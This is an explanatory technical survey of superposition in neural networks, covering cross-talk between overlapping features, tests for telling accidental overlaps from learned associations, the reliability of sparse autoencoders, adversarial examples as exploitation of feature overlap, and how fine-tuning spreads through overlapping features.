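Large language models have the same kind of narrow layer between their features and their output tokens. The small model has 16 output tokens for each dimension. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, which is over 31 tokens for each dimension. By this measure, Llama's output is more crowded than the small model's. But Llama also has many more layers, which could help correct false links, and its developers trained it on far more text.

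In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that there was no further evidence for this. A larger sample might contain inputs that activate both features. A strong negative weight may also be useful because it keeps its target feature inactive, in which case the weight is the reason the two features never appear together.

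A truly unused weight has no effect on how the model processes the texts in the sample. Researchers can filter out some unused connections by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how active its two features are together. Turner and colleagues found that these measures give results quite similar to effectiveness. They would take less computation in a large model, where researchers cannot test the helpfulness of every weight, but they do not show whether a connection is helpful or harmful.

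All these measurements are averages over ordinary text. The link to "utions" has little effect because other paths make that token very improbable whenever "IN" appears in such text. On an unusual input, these paths might suppress it less, so the same weight could affect the output much more. Turner and colleagues did not search for such inputs.

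## Telling cross-talk from associations learned from the data

The link from "IN" to "utions" was easy to judge because both are tokens, so anyone with the training text can check whether one ever follows the other. Most odd links in a larger model connect features that a sparse autoencoder has estimated and a second model has described in words. Cross-talk is only one of several possible explanations for these links.

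### Four explanations for an odd link

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of features that look unrelated but have strongly overlapping directions in two small language models. They then asked two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, whether the features in each pair had anything in common. The answers illustrate that such overlaps can arise in very different ways.

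Two representations may overlap because of how the network stores them rather than because of an association in the data. One overlapping pair consists of references to New Guinea and terms for file compression. Neither judge could find a connection between them, so the overlap may be accidental, though the judges may have missed something.

The link may also reflect a regularity in the data. Another pair links text about imprisonment with statistics. GPT-5-mini's explanation was that writing about prisons often includes figures, so predicting numbers there makes a model more accurate.

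Sometimes people overlook a similarity of meaning. DeepSeek-V3 connected "dear", as a term of affection, with the idea of the sacred, because both concern things of deep personal value. A language model learns meaning from text, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one, but the two words need not appear together, only in similar contexts. The explanation is also easy to misuse, because an ingenious person can find a link between almost any pair. For example, neither judge saw a link between "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration, but Gong and colleagues suggest that his deafness could provide one.

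Finally, the tools may make a pair look odd. In one pair, one dictionary entry is described as the letters "acher" and the other as references to minimum-wage researchers. One such researcher is called Wascher, so both entries probably respond to the same piece of that name and look unrelated only because of their written descriptions. Shi and colleagues also point out that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several entries. Those entries may then overlap because they represent the same thing.

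### Five tests

Five tests can help distinguish cross-talk from associations learned from the data. Comparing an association with the data and the loss shows whether it is justified. Changing the seed or width shows whether it depends on how the network stores its features, and interventions show whether the overlap between representations has any effect.

The most direct test is to look for the association in the training data, though many developers do not publish theirs. For two tokens, this means counting how often one follows the other. Testing two features also requires a reliable way to detect each of them in text. A count of zero doesn't prove that an association is accidental. A model that has read about Tuesday's meeting, Wednesday's meeting and Tuesday's seminar should give some probability to "Wednesday's seminar" even if the phrase never occurs in its training data.

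A second check is whether removing a link raises the loss. If it doesn't, the link isn't helpful in the sense that Turner and colleagues measured. But a justified link can look nearly useless when another path has the same effect. Suppose the correct token and its only competitor start with equal logits, and two paths each add 3 to the correct token's logit. The loss is 0.002 with both paths, 0.049 with one and 0.693 with neither. Removing either path alone raises the loss by only about 0.05, although removing both raises it by 0.69. The check can also mistake cross-talk for an association learned from the data, because removing helpful cross-talk, such as the link from "December" to "Christmas", raises the loss too.

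If chance decided which features overlap, the link between them should change when researchers retrain the network with a different random seed, as the interference weights did in Olah and colleagues' toy networks. But a link that disappears may still be a real pattern that only one run learned, and accidental links can persist across seeds, as they did in some of those toy networks. With estimated features, researchers must also match the features of one network to those of the other, and a bad match can make a link appear to have changed with the seed.

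Widening a layer should also reduce cross-talk, while a link that the data supports should remain. For random directions, quadrupling the width halves the typical overlap. At the extreme, a control network has a dimension for every feature or class, so nothing has to overlap. However, helpful overlap also shrinks with width, as it did in the word-list networks, so this test cannot distinguish helpful overlap from accidental overlap. Features can also share a neuron by chance, even in a layer with more neurons than it needs.

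Researchers need to vary only the width, because models from different families differ in too many other ways. For example, Gong and colleagues found that, by one of their measures, steering had a larger effect in Gemma-2-2B than in the much smaller GPT-2 Small.

The remaining test is to intervene on the source feature and measure how the output changes. Suppose the source direction w_j and the target direction w_i have length 1 and an overlap of 0.4. Adding 10w_j to the hidden state raises a readout along w_i by 4. To test whether the overlap causes the change in the output, researchers can instead add 10(w_j − 0.4w_i), which leaves that readout unchanged. If the output still changes as much, something other than the overlap is causing it.

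This control assumes that the network reads the target along w_i, which may not be true. The intervention also shows only that an overlap has an effect, not why the two directions overlap. For example, "December" would pass the test as a source for "Christmas", even though the network could have learned that association from the data. And if the added vector is much longer than any that occurs on ordinary text, the effect may never occur there.

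### Which overlaps take effect

Researchers usually measure overlap by cosine similarity, the inner product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. Costa and Tolooshams also take into account how the features are used, by multiplying the three quantities introduced earlier:

I_ij = ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ × P(both active) × E[z_i z_j | both active]

Here w_i and w_j are directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and z_i and z_j are its estimates of the feature values. They call I_ij effective interference. It comes from the squared length of the reconstructed hidden state, which for two features is

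z_1² + z_2² + 2z_1z_2⟨w_1, w_2⟩

The last term is the joint contribution of the two features, and I_12 is half its average. The features reinforce each other in the reconstruction when I_12 is positive and partly cancel when it is negative.

Ranking pairs of features by effective interference can give a very different order from ranking them by cosine similarity. Suppose two features have directions that overlap by 0.8, but are active together on only one input in a million, with values of 1. Their effective interference is 0.0000008. Another pair overlaps by only 0.05, but both features are active together on 2% of inputs, with values of 2. Its effective interference is 0.004, which is 5,000 times as large.

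Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of sparse autoencoder on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. Each had 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 40 active at a time. The total squared overlap between directions rose during training, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. Someone looking only at cosine similarity would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

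Their analysis suggests a reason. In a simplified autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share the same directions, a training step on an input with two active features pushes the two features' directions towards a right angle. Features that are never active together get no such push. The proof covers only two active features and one small step, but in the trained autoencoders of this type, features that were often strongly active together overlapped little, as expected.

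In autoencoders with a separate encoder, by contrast, features that were often active together tended to have positively overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder's readout of one feature responded very little to the direction of the other, so there was little cross-talk in the encoder. The positive and negative interference terms together made up roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. Because they partly cancelled, the net contribution was only 15–25%, which shows that a small total can hide many strong interactions.

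Effective interference is a better guide than cosine similarity to which overlaps are active on ordinary text. But Costa and Tolooshams stress that it does not show whether an interaction helps the language model or affects its behaviour, which depends on how the model's later layers use the hidden state. Finding out whether these overlaps change the output still requires an intervention or an analysis of the weights.

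### Odd overlaps that recur across models

Gong and colleagues selected their pairs by cosine similarity but tested them by intervention. They used existing sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, for the main parts of every layer in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini described each feature, and a text-embedding model scored how similar the descriptions were. For 180 target features in Pythia and 480 in GPT-2, the researchers chose source features with unrelated descriptions and varying degrees of overlap with the target.

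They then added the source direction to the activations while the model completed sentences that called for the target. They mainly measured how similar the predicted next tokens were to the tokens that activate the target most strongly. In one example from Pythia, steering along a surname feature raised the probability of "Berlin" after "In the next week, we will go to" by 2.5 percentage points.

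Sources with more overlap generally had larger effects, even after a regression controlled for the similarity of the descriptions. This would be expected from cross-talk. The effects were about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2 than in Pythia, although the trend was similar. The researchers tried several steering strengths for each sentence and kept the best result, so the figures show what steering can achieve rather than its typical effect.

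The measure also counts some surprising results as successes. In one example, the target was expressions of sadness and the sentence was "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly". Steering raised the probabilities of "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" and lowered those of "bad" and "guilty". Words for opposite emotions tend to have similar embeddings, so steering can move the output towards the target's general topic but away from its meaning.

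A second method computed steering vectors from gradients for the tokens that most strongly activate a source feature. Its effects were roughly ten times as large, but they hardly depended on the overlap between the dictionary directions. Vectors from unrelated features worked better than vectors from the target feature. This is hard to explain if the overlap causes the effect. Gong and colleagues suggest that gradients may not follow the overlaps the autoencoder defines.

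They also tested whether overlaps found in the two small models predict influence in larger ones. They collected tokens that activate features overlapping with a target type, such as locations, and placed them in front of a prompt. An attempt succeeded if it brought tokens of the target type into the model's 30 most likely predictions. For the larger models, they pooled the tokens found in Pythia and GPT-2. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was for high-overlap tokens than for random ones.

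| Target type | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Numbers | 0.9 | −4.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Science | −5.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| People | −3.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Animals | −1.3 | −3.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Emotions | 5.5 | 3.1 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Colours | −3.9 | −1.4 | 1.0 | −2.1 | 0.6 |
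| Times | 4.0 | 10.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.8 |

In the three larger models, 15 of the 24 comparisons show a statistically significant advantage, of between 1.3 and 6.0 points. That is too many to be explained by chance, but the effects are small. They also don't closely match the effects in the small models. High-overlap tokens for animals did worse than random ones in both small models but better in all three larger ones. High-overlap tokens for times had strong effects in the small models but no clear effect in either Llama model. If the larger models had inherited the same overlaps, one would expect a closer match.

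Steering the larger models with gradient vectors gave success rates above 95% for locations, names and emotions, but only after tuning the strength. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often random vectors succeed when tuned in the same way. At a quarter of their original strength, 149 of 174 vectors also lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

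Finally, Gong and colleagues searched for odd overlaps that occur in both small models. They found 459,229 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.4, unrelated descriptions and a similar pair in the other model. At least one of the two judges rated 27.7% of these pairs as plausibly related. The judges differed widely, with GPT-5-mini rating 26.8% as related and DeepSeek-V3 only 9.5%.

In a further test, GPT-5-mini compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were about equally similar. It judged the high-overlap pair to be more related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. So at least some of the supposedly unrelated pairs are related in ways that comparing their descriptions missed.

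### Why an accidental overlap might recur

Gong and colleagues conclude on their conference slide that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". This seems to contradict the toy experiments, where interference weights changed with the seed. But Gong and colleagues compared two different models trained on similar kinds of text, not two runs of the same model, and the results can be reconciled in several ways.

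The overlaps may be of different kinds. Pythia-70M has a width of 512, so 32,768 evenly spread directions would typically overlap by about 0.04, but the shared pairs overlap by more than 0.4. For random directions, the bound given earlier puts the chance of finding even one such pair in a whole dictionary at about two in a billion. A shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't explain these overlaps by itself, and something else must have drawn the directions together. The small overlaps caused by crowding could still differ from one run to the next.

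A relation in the data would make the same overlap recur in both models, and so would shared spelling. One of the pairs links playing cards to an author named Card, and any model trained on English text will encounter both. In these cases the overlap recurs because it isn't accidental, and it looks accidental only because of how the features are described.

The data could also determine which features overlap without supporting a link between them. In the toy models, overlap between features that are rarely active together can add very little to a network's error. If the same pairs can overlap with little added error in both models, the same unjustified links could appear in both. Cross-talk would then be predictable from the data but still harmful or useless. This would also fit Olah and colleagues' finding that, in some settings, two toy networks arranged their features in the same way.

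Some matches must also be due to chance. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million possible pairs, and a pair counted as shared if the descriptions in the two models had a similarity above only 0.5. Directions may also have a common component, which would give many unrelated pairs a high cosine similarity.

Learned relations and shared spelling probably explain a good part of the recurring overlaps, given how often GPT-5-mini chose the high-overlap pairs. But most pairs remain unexplained, and the published results do not show how many of them are accidents. It would help to train one architecture several times and count how many matches remain after re-pairing the features at random. Pairs should also lower the loss if they recur because of a real relation, but not if they recur only because combining them did little harm.

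### How far to trust estimated features

All comparisons between features also depend on the dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams trained each type of autoencoder three times on the same language model, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. About 25% of the directions had a near match in another run (a cosine similarity above 0.9) in the most consistent type, and 3% did in the least consistent. The overall patterns of overlap and effective interference were stable across runs. Statistics over a whole dictionary may therefore be more reliable than any individual pair in it, and a pair that disappears in another run may reflect the autoencoder rather than the language model.

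A dictionary can also look convincing without having found the network's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the control experiment mentioned earlier on activations from Gemma-2-2B. They restricted autoencoders so that each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In an interpretability test, a language model described a feature from examples, and a second copy used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.90.

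Two other tests are more relevant to cross-talk. One measures how accurately the single best dictionary entry detects a concept, such as the language of a text (guessing would score 0.5). The other checks whether editing dictionary entries can change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The results below are for one type of autoencoder.

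| Limit on the directions | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a particular feature. They infer that the restricted autoencoders score well without aligning with the true features. This holds for close alignment, but a limit of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by about 37°, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was orthogonal to its starting direction. The stricter limit of 0.95 gives stronger evidence, because it reduces this figure to about 0.3 and the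 editing score still falls only from 0.72 to 0.68.

Across 30 comparisons, the ordinary autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in all 30, were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21, and were significantly better at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general. When a dictionary has more than 70,000 entries, almost any concept will have one that detects it fairly well. Shi and colleagues add that a network may not use a feature even if the feature has a good description. Testing a claim about what a feature does therefore requires an intervention, but the editing results suggest that even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the dictionary has the right directions.

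Researchers can test autoencoders directly on artificial data, because they know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

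When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best type of dictionary recovered 43% of the features and the other types only 7–9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. Training does the least to weaken accidental links from rare features, so a search for accidental associations that relies on such a dictionary may miss many of the features most likely to cause them.

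## Cross-talk as a cause of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, even though its correct class is the same. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have found adversarial examples for essentially every kind of neural network, but they still disagree about the cause. One possibility is cross-talk. Training does almost nothing to reduce cross-talk for combinations of features that don't occur in the data, and an attacker can search for the combination that does the most damage.

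### How small changes add up

On ordinary inputs, a bias and a ReLU can remove most of the cross-talk at a readout. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an attacker can get past this filter by making tiny changes to many features, chosen so that their contributions all push the same readout in the same direction.

Suppose that in the earlier layer with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, every overlap is either 0.03 or −0.03, and that a later layer treats a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. The attacker can make an absent feature look present by raising each of the roughly 5,000 features that overlap positively with it by 0.004. Each change adds only 0.00012 to the readout, but together they add 0.6. If the overlaps of these features had random signs, the same changes would typically add up to less than 0.01.

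Attacks usually have to stay within a size limit, such as a maximum length for the vector of changes. The changes in this example have a length of about 0.28, less than half of what the attacker would need to raise the absent feature itself to 0.6. In general, if all feature directions have length 1, the best change of length r for raising the readout of feature i is proportional to row i of WᵀW, the table of overlaps. It raises the readout by

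r√(1 + S)

where S is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the others. Without overlap, the same attack would raise the readout by only r. When the directions are evenly spread, 1 + S equals d/m, so the squared error that an attacker can cause in a linear readout grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension. In the layer with 10,000 features, it is ten times as large as it would be without overlap.

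Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models in this way, using whichever row did the most harm. The models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, as the formula suggests. They also acknowledged compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

An attacker can set every feature directly in a toy model but can change only the pixels in an image classifier's input, and the early layers may filter out many of the small changes before they reach a crowded layer. However, a false reading in one layer becomes an input to the next, so Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit overlap again at every layer.

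### The most damaging change in a linear network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task for which they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each class has one or more inputs that count as evidence for it, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. Each network compresses the inputs linearly into m dimensions and uses these to compute a logit for each of d classes. Even with more classes than dimensions, the networks classified more than 95% of examples correctly.

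The correct class depends only on sums of inputs, so the researchers could recompute it after every change. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer didn't.

During training, the network learned nearly the same direction for all the evidence for a class, and the readout of that class nearly lined up with it, so one vector w_c can stand for both. Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from its true class s to a target class t. The difference between the two logits is ⟨w_t − w_s, h⟩. If W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, a change δ to the input increases this difference by

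⟨w_t − w_s, W_e δ⟩ = ⟨W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s), δ⟩

For a δ of fixed length, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this largest when δ points in the same direction as the other vector. The most damaging change is therefore

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

and it changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to ⟨w_c, w_t⟩ − ⟨w_c, w_s⟩. If all the class directions were orthogonal, this would be zero for every class except s and t. When they overlap, the attack also changes evidence for classes that have nothing to do with either.

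Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in a plane. The first lies along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1). If the third lies along (0.71, 0.71), it overlaps equally with both, so an attack from the first class to the second does not change the evidence for the third. If the third lies along (0.71, −0.71), the formula gives a change in evidence of 1 for the second class, −1 for the first and −1.41 for the third. The largest change is then to the evidence for the third class, which is neither the correct answer nor the target. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression does not by itself determine the attack.

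The researchers compared the formula with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the size limit. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about 0. Adding a ReLU and biases to the output made almost no difference.

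This agreement is expected in a linear network, because the gradient of the difference between two logits is exactly the vector in the formula. A gradient attack should find that vector even if no directions overlapped. The results of attacks without access to gradients are more informative, and these attacks moved the same way to some extent. With 90 classes, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs had a similarity of 0.79, and one that uses random search had 0.55.

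The control experiments are more convincing. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned orthogonal class directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size the researchers tried. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one. They then increased the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Width of the network | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
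|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

(The errors with one class per dimension don't contradict the failed attacks if the network already got those inputs wrong, or if the change altered their correct class.)

The number of classes alone does not explain the fall in accuracy, which was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. In another control, the researchers kept one class direction orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

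### Why an attack on one network can work on another

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another that was trained independently. Stevinson and colleagues explain this with the same formula, which depends only on the inner products between directions. Rotating or reflecting all the directions together doesn't change their inner products, so if two networks have the same inner products, the same change to the input is the most damaging for both, even if their activations look completely different.

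Whether two networks learned the same overlaps depended on the data. The researchers trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of three kinds of data. For each kind, they tested all 45 pairs of networks to see how often a successful attack on one also worked on the other. When the inputs were independent, only 5% of attacks transferred. When each input tended to be active together with a partner from another class, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours were often active together, 98% transferred.

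The overlaps also became more alike across networks in the same order. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between the overlaps of two networks was 0.18 with independent inputs, 0.47 with paired inputs and 0.92 with the cycle. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to training, which keeps features that are often active together from interfering. Strongly correlated inputs leave only one good arrangement, so every network learns it, whereas independent inputs allow many. This also supports one possible explanation for why odd overlaps recur across language models, which is that the data can determine which features overlap without supporting a link between them.

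### Image classifiers

In a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of small patches, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class logits and varied its width from two to ten.

The formula no longer gives the best change to the pixels, because many nonlinear layers lie between the image and the narrow layer. So the researchers compared two lists of numbers for each successful attack. The first estimates, from gradients, how much the pixel changes shift each class's logit. The second gives the inner product of each class direction with w_t − w_s, which depends only on the final layer's weights. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation between the lists. In one attack that changed the classification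 from "truck" to "car", the pixel changes also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the logit for "horse".

The attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 on its scale of 0 to 255:

| Width | Average size of overlap | Correlation of the two lists | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
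| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The geometry of the final layer predicts which other classes an attack affects, and predicts it better when the layer is narrower. Low accuracy at a width of two does not fully explain this, because ResNet-50, a different kind of image network, stayed above 94% accuracy at every width and its correlation still fell from 0.80 at a width of two to 0.33 at ten. Increasing weight decay had a similar effect in a vision transformer without the extra layer. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance in its activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

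Some of the correlation is unavoidable, though. In a layer with two dimensions, two numbers determine the changes in all ten logits. An attack that raises the target logit relative to the original class has to move the hidden state in a direction within 90° of w_t − w_s, which tightly limits how the other eight logits can change.

The accuracies under attack are a bigger problem for the theory. In the artificial task, giving every class its own dimension eliminated successful attacks. Here it reduced the average overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, and fell relative to accuracy on ordinary images. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images improved with width. That seems fair, but the numbers also suggest that overlap between class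 directions in the final layer is not the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, might still be.

The overlaps were also far from random, since networks trained from different seeds had very similar ones. The direction for "cat" was close to the one for "dog", for example. An attack that follows these overlaps is partly using real similarities between classes. Networks first trained on millions of other images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Their class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If attacks still transfer between such networks, the shared geometry of their final layers can't be the reason.

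### Adversarial training and the number of features

If overlap makes a network vulnerable, making the network more robust might reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis tested both directions in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. First they trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active on 10% to 100% of inputs, since sparser features lead to more superposition. Under the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, vulnerability correlated with the number of features per dimension (r ≈ 0.99).

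Gorton and Lewis relied mainly on a gradient attack, which gave a less regular result. Vulnerability still rose overall, but it dropped sharply where the features formed opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair receives cross-talk from only one other, so little cross-talk adds up, which may explain the drop. Changing how often features are active also changes the models' test inputs. They argue that this should make the sparse models look more robust than they are, so the true relationship may be stronger.

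They then used adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. The resulting models stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair of models they compared in detail, the robust model's features overlapped about half as much on average. Robust models were often less vulnerable than their number of features would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

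The evidence from a real network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, that other researchers had trained to different levels of adversarial robustness. Sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active entries reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But adversarial training might also make activations easier to reconstruct by concentrating them in fewer dimensions, whether or not the features overlap less.

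They also found that PGD attacks raised the number of active dictionary entries in the last group of layers from 126 to 351 on average, while a simpler, single-step attack raised it only to 128. One would expect the larger increase if attacks work by changing many features at once, but it could also happen because attacked images produce activations unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They measured an effective number of features from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. If q_i is the share of the total activation that belongs to entry i, this number is

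F = exp(−Σ q_i log q_i)

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. In toy models, values of F obtained this way correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with values calculated directly from the weights.

The researchers applied adversarial training to several kinds of network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and on CIFAR-10. The effect on F depended on the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network. With two classes, F as much as doubled, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, but those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell in the early layers and rose steeply in the later ones.

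These results contradict the simple prediction that a more robust network must represent fewer features. They conflict less with the additive mechanism, because F measures how evenly a network uses its dictionary entries, not how much their directions overlap. A wide layer can double its features without new overlap if it still has fewer features than neurons. A network could also store more features and arrange them so that less cross-talk gets through the filters. The results are also compatible with Gorton and Lewis's finding for ImageNet, because Bereska and colleagues would expect a network to lose features on a task with 1,000 classes.

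### Non-robust features in the data

The best-known alternative explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class of ordinary images but don't survive small changes. They altered images so that a network would misclassify them, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned, and trained new networks on the results. The new networks classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

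If this explanation is right, the network links the altered pixels to its answer because of a pattern in the data that people don't see, so the adversarial example does not come from an accidental association.

The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues shows that overlap can produce adversarial examples even without fragile patterns in the data. Every input in the task is genuine evidence for one class, and attacks succeeded only when there were fewer dimensions than classes. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their results don't rule out that a network without overlap could be vulnerable because it relies on fragile patterns.

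Small changes to an input can add up even when representations don't overlap. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that changes too small to notice can accumulate in a network because it is largely linear. Even a single weighted sum over thousands of pixels can change a lot when each pixel changes a little. Superposition adds to this vulnerability by letting an attacker use inputs that should be irrelevant to the decision.

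Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain the experiment with wrong labels, because an attack changes combinations of features that are useful in themselves. The linear model partly supports this. If the class directions have length 1, the attack in the formula changes the evidence for the target class in proportion to 1 − ⟨w_t, w_s⟩, which is never negative. Even an attack that depends mostly on overlap therefore includes some real evidence for the target, and a new network could learn from it. Repeating the experiment in a network with known overlaps would be a good test of this idea, but neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues did so.

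In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two explanations by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. Elimadi tested this in the toy model of Gorton and Lewis, with 30 features scaled up to values as high as 6 and 70 scaled down to at most 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. Ordinary training removed none of them at the two sparsest levels.

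The result is clean, but the set-up nearly guarantees it. The attacks had a length of 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature could have. A network gains little from storing features that the attack can swamp. "Non-robust" here means only "weak", since the toy model has no classes for a fragile pattern to predict. In a separate experiment with equally strong features, adversarial training again removed more features than ordinary training, but Elimadi had chosen the range of sparsity in which this happens consistently.

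It is still unclear how much of the vulnerability of large networks comes from cross-talk. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that the mechanism persists in larger models because they store more features as well as having more dimensions. In a preliminary test on a version of CLIP, a much larger image model, they replaced the activations for attacked images with reconstructions from existing sparse autoencoders. The model recovered the correct answer on only 1–2% of the images in three earlier layers and 11% in the last. Most of the harmful change therefore lies in activity that the autoencoders can represent, but this doesn't show that overlap between features caused it.

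Measuring how much cross-talk contributes to adversarial examples would require reducing the overlap between representations in a trained network without changing anything else. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this outside toy models.

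## How fine-tuning spreads through overlapping features

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller data set, changes the model's weights, whereas an adversarial attack exploits overlap by changing the input. If fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it may also strengthen others that overlap with it, and the model may then behave differently on inputs unrelated to the new data.

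### How an update reaches other features

Suppose a layer computes its hidden state as h = Ax, where x is the input to the layer and A is a matrix of weights. All feature directions have length 1, and a later layer reads feature i as ⟨w_i, h⟩. To raise this readout on a training input x, gradient descent follows the gradient of the readout with respect to A, which is w_i xᵀ. A step of size η therefore adds η w_i xᵀ to A. On another input x′, the hidden state changes by η⟨x, x′⟩w_i, and the readout of any feature j changes by

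η ⟨x, x′⟩ ⟨w_i, w_j⟩

The last factor is 1 for feature i itself, so when the update raises the readout of feature i by 1, it changes the readout of feature j by the cosine similarity of their directions. If the similarity is 0.3, the readout of feature j rises by 0.3. If the similarity is negative, the readout falls.

The factor ⟨x, x′⟩ determines which inputs the update affects. If x′ is orthogonal to x, the update changes nothing on x′, however close the feature directions are. Fine-tuning affects an unrelated prompt only if the prompt's activations overlap with those of the training data, or if training also changes a bias, which adds the same vector on every input.

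Most pairs of features in a wide layer overlap only slightly, so raising one feature barely moves most of the others. But fine-tuning can raise many features at once, and their small effects on another feature add up if they have the same sign, as in an adversarial attack.

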